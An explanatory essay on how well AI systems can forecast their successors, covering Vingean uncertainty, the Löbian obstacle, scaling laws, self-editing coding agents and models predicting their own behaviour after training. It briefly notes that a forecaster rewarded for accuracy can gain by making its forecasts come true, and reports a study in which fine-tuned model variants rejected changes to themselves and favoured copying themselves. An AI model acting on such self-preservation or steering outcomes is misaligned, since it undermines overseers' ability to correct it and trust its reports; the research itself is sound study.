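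Steering events doesn't overcome Popper's argument. A company can aim for a battery with twice the capacity and fund research until someone builds one, but its executives can't choose the chemistry before anyone has thought of it, and physics may not allow any chemistry that works. A forecaster's influence also makes its record harder to interpret, because a good Brier score may reflect power over events instead of foresight. If developers reward a system for accurate forecasts, it can gain by making them come true. Developers can reduce this problem by sealing the forecasts and asking about events that the system can't affect.

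### Predicting a smarter mind

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, doubted that people could foresee a future shaped by minds much smarter than theirs, a problem he had met as a novelist. *What is Vinge's principle?* gives his rule that "characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors", because an author who knew exactly what such a character would do would need to be equally smart.

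Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, replied with examples from chess. *Vingean uncertainty* points out that the programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, knew that it would try to win and could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns.

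Chess ratings put a number on this. If one player's Elo rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}.$$

A 400-point rating lead gives an expected score of 10/11, or about 0.91 per game. A draw counts as half a win, so over 100 games this could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. A spectator can make this forecast from the ratings alone, without understanding the moves.

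Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by copying them, but weaker players can still predict some of its moves. Even a beginner can guess a forced move, and someone with enough time could predict any move by working through the program by hand. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who examined one a second would need more than 1,100 years to follow three minutes of its calculations. The limit here is speed, as it was for Lewis and Richardson's predictor.

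Forecasting the winner of a chess game relies on fixed rules, a known goal and a record of past games. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. A system that acts in the wider world isn't limited to a short list of moves, and its opponents may not know all the ways to win. The forecast also fails if it assumes the wrong goal. If we predict that a friend will drive to the airport, but the friend secretly wants to go to the beach, better driving only makes the prediction more certain to fail.

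### Proof before self-change

The designer of a more capable successor has to approve it without knowing exactly what it will do. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies this to agents that build other agents or rewrite their own code. Such an agent has to reason about its successor's future actions in general terms, for example by proving that they will all meet some condition, because it can't go through them one by one.

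In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs. It makes a change only after proving, from axioms about its hardware, surroundings and goals, that changing now will bring more expected reward than continuing to search. The proof is only as reliable as the axioms, and the machine has to forgo any useful change that it can't prove would help. The more recent Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes on benchmarks instead of proving that they help.

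A machine that relies on proof also has trouble trusting a successor that reasons as well as it does. Let *T* be the formal system in which the agent writes its proofs, and let □*φ* mean "*T* can prove *φ*". The successor also uses *T*, and takes an action whenever it proves that the action is safe. To approve this policy in advance, the agent would like to prove, for every statement *φ* of that kind,

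$$\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi.$$

The formula □*φ* → *φ* means that if the successor proves a statement *φ*, then *φ* is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a system like *T* proves this formula for some *φ*, it also proves *φ*. The agent can therefore prove that the successor would be right about a statement only if the agent can already prove that statement. If *T* could prove the formula for every statement, it could prove that 0 = 1. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

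The agent can instead approve a successor that uses a weaker system, if *T* can prove that the weaker system is reliable. But that successor can then approve only an agent that uses a still weaker system. If the first agent starts with 100 such levels, they run out after about 100 generations, although each generation was supposed to be more capable than the last.

The obstacle applies only to a general proof, made inside the same system, that the successor's reasoning is sound. The agent could still check the proof behind each of the successor's actions before allowing it, though this would be slow. It could also judge the successor by its record, as people do when they trust a colleague without proof that the colleague is always right.

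### Trust without proof

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, replaces proof with probabilities. Their algorithm assigns a probability to every mathematical statement and keeps revising it. They treat these probabilities as market prices and require that no trader using an efficient strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Such an algorithm gradually assigns high probability to the claim that its axioms will not produce a contradiction in any proof up to a given length, even though it can't prove that they never will.

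The algorithm also comes to treat its own later probabilities as reliable. Roughly, if it learned that it would later give a statement a probability above 90%, it would give that statement about 90% or more now. It can also handle a version of the machine with the lamps, in the form of a statement that is true if and only if the algorithm gives it a probability below 50% today. If the price, which is the algorithm's probability, were clearly below 50%, the statement would be true and traders could profit by buying, while if it were clearly above 50%, the statement would be false and they could profit by selling. For a series of such statements, one for each day, the price therefore approaches 50%.

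These guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. They also support trust only in a later stage of the same algorithm, with more time to run. An agent would need some other reason to trust a successor with a new design or new goals.

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, asks what an agent can gain by revising itself. The agent can consult only a fixed body of information, but it can rewrite every part of itself, including the part that makes the revisions. If the agent can compute every step of this process from that information, one ordinary program with the same information could simulate the whole process. The agent therefore can't learn to decide a question that no such program could decide, such as the halting problem for programs with that information.

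An agent can still make practical progress within the same class of solvable problems, because storing more answers can make it much faster. Since the class stays the same, an earlier version of the agent could in principle work out what a later version will have done by any given step, if it had the same information and enough time. That information would include anything new the later version receives from users or experiments, which the earlier version may have no way to get.

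Questions without a deadline are again harder. Lu proves that no general procedure can always tell when a self-revising agent's answer has changed for the last time, even if the answer can change only once. For example, an agent could answer "this program never stops" and change its answer only if it sees the program stop. Until then, nobody can tell in every case whether the answer will change.

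An agent can know that it has finished learning when it knows enough about the problem. In Lu's example, a teacher secretly chooses some of the last three binary digit positions. For any whole number, the teacher then says whether an odd number of the digits in those positions are 1. The answers for 1, 2 and 4 reveal which positions the teacher chose. The answers for 3, 5 and 6 do not, because the answer for 6 always follows from the answers for 3 and 5. An agent that was right about all three might still be wrong about 1.

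Lu also tested when an agent should stop asking the teacher, using similar rules with 8, 12 or 16 digits and a target error of at most 2%. In one setting, nine-tenths of the questions came from a narrow group and the rest from the full range. When the agent stopped after its predictions were unchanged at two checks in a row, its error was above the target in 193 of 600 trials. When it first had to pass a test on 252 fresh questions, it never stopped with an error above the target. But this test raised the average number of answers it needed from 27 to about 1,030, and in 12% of trials it never passed.

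## How well AI systems predict the systems that will succeed them

The proofs about self-prediction don't rule out approximate forecasts, and researchers have begun to measure how accurate such forecasts are for AI. Their accuracy depends largely on how the successor is made. Developers can train a larger model with the same recipe as the last one, an AI agent can edit the program it runs on, or a person or a machine can have a new research idea and build a model on it.

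*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. Changing the scaffold is usually faster and easier to undo than changing the model's weights. Its effects should also be easier to forecast, because a scaffold is a program that people and other AI systems can read line by line. Nobody can yet reliably predict what a model will do from a list of changes to its weights.

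### A larger model from the same recipe

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss is its average surprise per token, −ln *P*, the same measure as in the tests of historical models apart from the units. Scaling laws relate this loss to the size of the model and the amount of training text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a widely used one to more than 400 training runs:

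$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that would remain no matter how large *N* and *D* became. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Making both the model and the training data ten times larger takes about 100 times as much computation and lowers the loss to about 1.81.

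Shortly after OpenAI began training GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, its researchers predicted the model's final loss on a set of the company's own code. They extrapolated from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and reported that the prediction was very accurate. They also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve some programming problems. But they said other abilities were still hard to predict, such as performance on a test where larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 did much better.

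Later work suggests that this difficulty is common. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data on how scores on particular tasks change as loss falls. After a suitable transformation, the scores closely followed a straight line in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the trend.

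A score can jump even while the skills behind it improve steadily. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If its success on each step rises from 80% to 90% to 98%, its success on whole problems rises from 11% to 35% to 82%. Something similar may explain why forecasters greatly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark. A score that gives credit for each step would rise more smoothly, but *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that a careful choice of measure removes only some of the irregularity. Some scores get worse as models grow, and others get worse and then recover.

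Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) give two further reasons in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*: averaging the loss over all tokens discards information about which tokens the model predicts poorly, and no single family of curves fits every task. They trained a neural network on the records of publicly available models and used it to extrapolate each model's progress. Its predictions of accuracy on 66 tasks had a mean absolute error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data. The network forecasts other AI systems quite well, but only on tests that already exist.

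*Small-Scale Experiments* also reports that models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even when nobody could have predicted those abilities beforehand. A developer can therefore use one model to guess what a differently built model will do at the same loss. This doesn't help with the most advanced model, because no earlier model has reached its loss.

### An archive of self-edited agents

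*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which coding agents edit their own scaffolds. The system starts with one agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

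The chance that an agent becomes a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has, but it never reaches zero. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore become the ancestor of the best one many rounds later. The system's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The system did worse when each new agent had to build on the latest one.

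The Darwin Gödel Machine makes no explicit forecasts, but it chooses parents by score, on the assumption that an agent that solves more programming problems will also write better successors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is key, and defend it by arguing that editing an agent's code is itself a programming problem.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, drops this assumption. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement. For example, an agent might score highly because of a feature that makes its code hard to extend. They therefore measure an agent's potential by its clade metaproductivity, which is based on the combined performance of the agent and all its descendants (its clade).

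Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, set out how the system uses this measure. It counts the successes *s* and failures *f* of every agent in a clade on all the tasks they have attempted. To choose the next parent, it draws a random number for each agent from the distribution

$$\text{Beta}\big(\kappa(1+s),\ \kappa(1+f)\big)$$

and picks the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is centred near the clade's success rate and gets narrower as the results accumulate, so a clade with few results occasionally gets a chance. The constant *κ* controls how narrow it is. The table shows two invented agents, each with three children and 20 tasks per agent.

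| | Agent's own successes | Children's successes | Clade total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 of 20 | 4, 5 and 3 | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Agent B | 8 of 20 | 11, 12 and 13 | 44 of 80 (55%) |

The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A as the next parent, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine with *κ* = 1 would choose B over A almost every time.

An agent with no children is the only member of its clade, so the estimate depends only on its own score. Cattle breeders have the same trouble with young bulls, because they judge a bull by its daughters' milk. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* mentions a theorem that anyone who knew the true clade metaproductivity could, under some assumptions, simulate the original Gödel machine, which changes itself only after a proof. But the true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so knowing it would require an excellent forecast.

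### Choosing changes without a test

Choosing better parents may do more to shorten the search than to improve the final result. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compares the Darwin and Huxley machines, both started from an agent that solved 60.0% of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The Darwin machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley machine 88.3%, a difference of one task, but the Huxley machine took less than half as long.

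Their own system, ELITE, reached 85.6% without testing any new agent on the tasks during the search. In each generation, it proposes several improvements and builds each one separately from the same parent agent. It then reads the resulting programs, identifies which changes complement or conflict with one another, and combines the compatible ones into a single new agent. Simple checks make sure the agent runs, and performance collapsed without them.

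A language model could judge from code alone which changes to keep, almost as well as the other systems could by testing them. But ELITE doesn't estimate how much each change will help, so nobody can score its judgments individually or tell how much of the improvement came from good judgment rather than from making many sensible changes.

All these systems rely on the fact that agents which get better at writing code are getting better at the kind of work that produces their successors. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that an agent which got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at rewriting its own program. They therefore combine a part that does the task with a part that proposes changes, and let the agent edit both. In their experiments, agents added a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. A change-proposing part that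 had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots also produced better agents for grading mathematics.

Hyperagents are harder to forecast in one respect, because the process that produces their successors can also change. A forecaster who has learned what kinds of edits early agents make may find that later agents make different ones. However, Zhang and colleagues kept the underlying language models and the tests fixed. In their main experiments, they also kept the rule for choosing parents fixed. They say that their results don't establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

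### Forecasting an edit before testing it

*Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) adds an explicit forecaster, the Improvement Dynamics Model, to hyperagents. This program gives a language model a proposed edit, the parent agent's code and results, and the history of earlier edits, then asks it to predict what the edit will do. For each programming task, the language model gives probabilities for four outcomes: the new agent solves the task, submits a solution that fails, never finishes, or finishes without submitting anything.

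Adding up the probabilities of success gives a predicted score, *ŷ*. Let *b* be the amount by which the forecaster has been overestimating on average, and let *y* be the parent's actual score. The system asks for a revision when

$$\hat{y} - b < y.$$

Suppose the parent solved 50% of the tasks, the forecast for its child is 54%, and past forecasts were 8 points too high on average. The corrected forecast is 46%, which is below the parent's score, so the agent is shown the task-by-task predictions and gets one chance to revise its edit. The system then tests the new agent whatever the final forecast was. If it tested only promising edits, there would be no way to tell which of its pessimistic forecasts were wrong.

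Every five generations, an agent rewrites the forecaster's code and instructions based on its past errors. Xie and colleagues compare the old and rewritten versions on the next five edits, which neither version has seen. The rewritten version replaces the old one only if it has a lower Brier score on the task-by-task forecasts and no larger error in the overall score, after allowing for bias. On the coding tasks, the rewritten version had the lower Brier score in 19 of 28 comparisons. If rewriting made no difference, there would be about a 4% chance of a result at least this good, although the comparisons within a run are not fully independent.

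The forecasts were still far from reliable. In one case an update lowered the Brier score from 0.617 to 0.595. As in *Forecast-Dojo*, the score adds up the errors for every outcome, so giving each of the four a 25% chance would score 0.75. The forecaster seems to use the content of the edits as well as the parent's record. In a test on 15 edits to agents that reviewed papers and designed rewards for robots, showing it the edit reduced its error by about 16%.

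The starting agent solved 16.27% of 166 programming tasks that were not used in the search. Agents from the runs with forecasts improved on this by 13.25 percentage points, or about 22 tasks, while agents from the ordinary hyperagent runs improved by 5.42 points, or about nine tasks. These gains are medians over five runs.

However, the runs with forecasts also let agents reconsider their edits and used more than three times as many tokens. Xie and colleagues tried several variants to separate these effects. The table shows how many of ten fixed tasks a typical new agent solved, whether or not it was the best of its run.

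| Variant | When agents revise | Tasks solved by new agents | Tokens per run (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hyperagents | never | 17.0% | 49 |
| Second look, no forecast | always | 29.25% | 139 |
| Forecasts from a fixed forecaster | after a poor forecast | 28.25% | 135 |
| Forecasts from an improving forecaster | after a poor forecast | 29.5% | 170 |
| Forecasts from an improving forecaster | always | 36.5% | 208 |

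Most of the improvement over ordinary hyperagents appears with a second look alone, without forecasts. The best evidence that forecasts add something is the difference between 29.25% and 36.5%, since both variants revise every edit, but five runs are too few to be sure. Xie and colleagues also averaged the best score so far over each run. On this measure, the main version with forecasts beat the second look without forecasts by 4.4 points (95% interval −6.5 to 9.3).

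In one example, an agent had broken its own program by leaving some text outside quotation marks, and it ran out of permitted actions before it could fix it. The forecaster gave a 0.88 probability that the new agent would fail to finish each task. The agent then used its revision to fix the error. The forecast was useful because it saved a generation, but the forecaster had only spotted a bug that the agent already knew about.

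What a forecaster learns from one kind of work may carry over to others. Xie and colleagues took a forecaster that had evolved on paper reviewing and robotics and used it for grading mathematics. On 100 new tasks, the resulting agents were 4 percentage points more accurate than agents that started with an untrained forecaster.

### Predicting whether a research idea will work

A model built on new research ideas is harder to predict, because training runs are expensive and an AI system that helps to design its successor will have many more ideas than it can test. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five leading models to predict which ideas would work.

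The researchers used eight past competitions from the website Kaggle, with tasks such as identifying dog breeds in photographs and predicting taxi fares. Three of the models proposed changes to a middling solution and then carried them out. The researchers asked for changes that would improve the score in half the cases and worsen it in the other half. All five models then received the existing code, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. After the researchers excluded failed runs and unusable predictions, 269 proposed changes remained.

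| Model | Variance explained (*R*²) | Correlation | Right direction | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.62 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 69% | 0.21 |

The best model explained about half the variation in the results. Its accuracy depended heavily on the competition, with an *R*² of 0.94 for detecting abusive comments and 0.39 for dog breeds. Models' predictions were not noticeably more optimistic for their own ideas than for other models' ideas, so a bias toward its own ideas needn't stop a system from judging them.

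The slope shows how fast the predicted change grows with the actual one. Bansal and colleagues conclude from the low slopes that every model underestimates large changes. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted only 1.2. The models do underestimate large changes, but this doesn't show that they are too cautious. Results are often largest when something unforeseen also helped, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would underestimate them.

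Someone using the forecasts needs the reverse slope, which gives the average actual change for a given predicted change. It equals *R*² divided by the slope in the table, or 0.49/0.61 ≈ 0.8 for Opus 5.5. When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement therefore averaged about 0.8 standard deviations. By this measure its predictions were slightly too extreme, and those of the other four models were more so.

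The 82% figure may also somewhat overstate forecasting ability. Bansal and colleagues say the harmful ideas were plausible proposals, not deliberate sabotage, but a good programmer can often see that a change will be harmful. An agent trying to improve its successor would propose only ideas it expected to work, and those are harder to rank.

### What past experiments add

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions about work that is closer to training a language model than Kaggle competitions are. The researchers collected 2,653 experiments that had used almost 172,000 hours of computing on H100 processors. The experiments covered the initial training of small language models, further training in mathematics and programming, and ways to make a model run faster. Claude Opus 5 predicted how much each proposed change would improve on a fixed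 starting point. The researchers scored it mainly by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the changes matches the actual order and 0 if the two are unrelated.

The mean rank correlation across five research settings was 0.506 without records of earlier experiments and 0.774 with records from the same setting. Records from other settings helped less. In a separate test on five settings for the initial training of language models, they raised the correlation from 0.628 to 0.729.

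These records mattered more than the choice of model or the amount of reasoning. In one setting, the researchers tried 13 language models, and the weakest one with records did better than the strongest one without them. Without records, Opus 5's correlation rose only from 0.61 with the least reasoning time to 0.65 with the most. With records and the least reasoning time, it reached 0.89. Much of the error was therefore due to a lack of data, which Nosil and colleagues call a data limit in their work on evolution.

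Better predictions also led to better choices. When Opus 5 had to pick three of 16 candidate changes, the average loss from missing the best candidate fell by 58% when it had records from the same setting. In a longer test with eight rounds of choices, the best improvement found was 15.8% larger with those records and 11.6% larger with records from elsewhere. In one of the five settings, though, records from elsewhere made the choices very slightly worse.

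Relying on past experiments can lead to a wrong forecast, as happened with Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training. Variants of Muon had helped in several settings, so a simple statistical method that looked for similar past experiments predicted that a variant would also help in a setting called Nanochat. The variant did harm there because the Nanochat recipe already used Muon. Opus 5 predicted the harm almost exactly without any records. The same problem could arise whenever a lab adopts an improvement, because the next model's starting recipe already includes it.

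In earlier tests, models only had to predict which of two research ideas would do better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from published papers. They then gave it 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea dated from after the model's training data ended, and it chose correctly 77% of the time. On a set of unpublished ideas, which it could not have read about, it was right 63.6% of the time.

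Models without this special training scored about 50%, which may be better than chance. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, swapping the order of the two ideas, and counted an answer as right only if the model chose the better idea both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, so a score of about 50% might reflect some knowledge combined with a strong tendency to favour whichever idea came first, or second.

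The system outscored human experts, but only by a few pairs. On 45 pairs about language processing, it scored 64.4% and the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%, a difference of seven pairs. The researchers also picked the best expert on each topic afterwards, based on the same pairs. Those experts together scored 60.0%, two pairs behind the system.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result from a much smaller model. After training on past comparisons, a model with 8 billion parameters chose correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But their main test used ideas from the same years as the training examples, so the model could have learned which methods were performing best at the time. They also left out pairs with nearly equal results, which are the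 hardest to predict.

### Several changes ahead

Most of these tests look only one change ahead. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, every change starts from the same fixed system. Bansal and colleagues sometimes tested an idea that built on an earlier one, but they first gave the forecaster the earlier idea's code and actual score. The Improvement Dynamics Model also receives the parent agent's performance before it predicts the child's. Someone forecasting an AI system five generations ahead has none of this information, and nobody has yet proposed most of the changes that will lead to that system.

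A simple calculation illustrates how quickly accuracy could fall, though it doesn't measure any real system. Suppose each generation's quality depends only on that of the generation before, plus fresh random influences, and that neighbouring generations have a correlation of 0.7. The correlation between the present system and the one *n* generations later is then

$$r_n = 0.7^n.$$

The correlation falls to 0.49 after two generations, 0.34 after three, 0.24 after four and 0.17 after five, when it explains less than 3% of the variation.

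Correlations might not multiply like this. Suppose instead that the effects of five changes add up, and that a forecaster can predict each effect with a correlation of 0.7. If the effects are unrelated and equally variable, the correlation between the predicted and actual totals is still 0.7. Developers would also test each generation and could drop the failures, which would keep some errors from building up. But accuracy could fall faster than it would if correlations multiplied when an early change determines which later ones are possible, as it does in enzymes with epistasis.

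A system that looks only one change ahead can also reject changes that would help in the long run. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps mediocre agents because some lead to good ones later, but a forecaster that predicts only the next score will give them low ratings. Xie and colleagues suggest extending their model to sequences of edits whose early steps bring little immediate gain.

The searches by the Darwin Gödel Machine, hyperagents, ELITE and the Improvement Dynamics Model also kept the agent's language model fixed. Zhang and colleagues say their approach could in principle cover agents that rewrite their own training programs, but they left this for later because training is so expensive.

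### Predicting one's own behaviour after training

When developers do change the weights, they may want to know whether the retrained model will be honest and what goals it will pursue, as well as whether it will score higher. The original model might seem well placed to forecast this, since it is the system they will retrain.

There is some evidence that models can learn to predict what they would do now, with their present weights. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions. A model predicted its own answers better than a second model trained on the same examples did. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their responses. The models improved substantially, including on a kind of edit that was not in their training.

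*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) measured how strongly various models tended to agree with what someone told them, then trained each model to predict its own tendency. Every model predicted itself far better after training. But the training also changed the tendency, so a model could learn to describe its old behaviour accurately and still be wrong about its new behaviour.

Suppose a model's agreeableness measures 30 on some scale, and training it to answer "30" lowers the true value to 22. Its answer is now 8 points too high. Training it to answer "22" may move the true value again. The answer and the behaviour will match only if training settles at a point where it no longer changes what the model is predicting. Grunberg and Modigliani looked for this kind of fixed point in public forecasts, where the public's reaction changes the outcome instead of the developers' training. The trained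 models came closer to their targets when their behaviour moved less.

Models can also appear to gain self-knowledge because they have become more typical. On a test of discrimination, the models described themselves more accurately after training. But training had also made each model more typical, so predictions based only on the average behaviour of other models became more accurate too. The gain in self-knowledge is only the improvement that remains after subtracting this effect.

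Goals may be harder to forecast than habits, because training on one subject can affect another. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes 30 models that researchers fine-tuned on statements about what the model is. Even when these statements mentioned no goals or preferences, the training changed how models said they would choose when offered modification, replacement, copying or a say in how to set up a successor. Some variants rejected changes to themselves and approved of copying themselves more often than the original model did. A model that looked only for goals in the training statements would have found no sign of this change. However, the variants were answering single hypothetical questions, so their answers may not reveal much about how they would act.

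In a direct test, researchers would ask a model to predict how it will answer a set of questions after a particular round of training, and would seal the predictions until the training was over. They could then compare the predictions with two baselines. One is a forecast that no answers will change, which is hard to beat when training affects only a few of them. The other is a forecast from a different model that has seen the same training data and the first model's earlier answers. If the other model predicts just as well, the test shows that the first model can predict the effects of training, but not that it has any special knowledge of itself.
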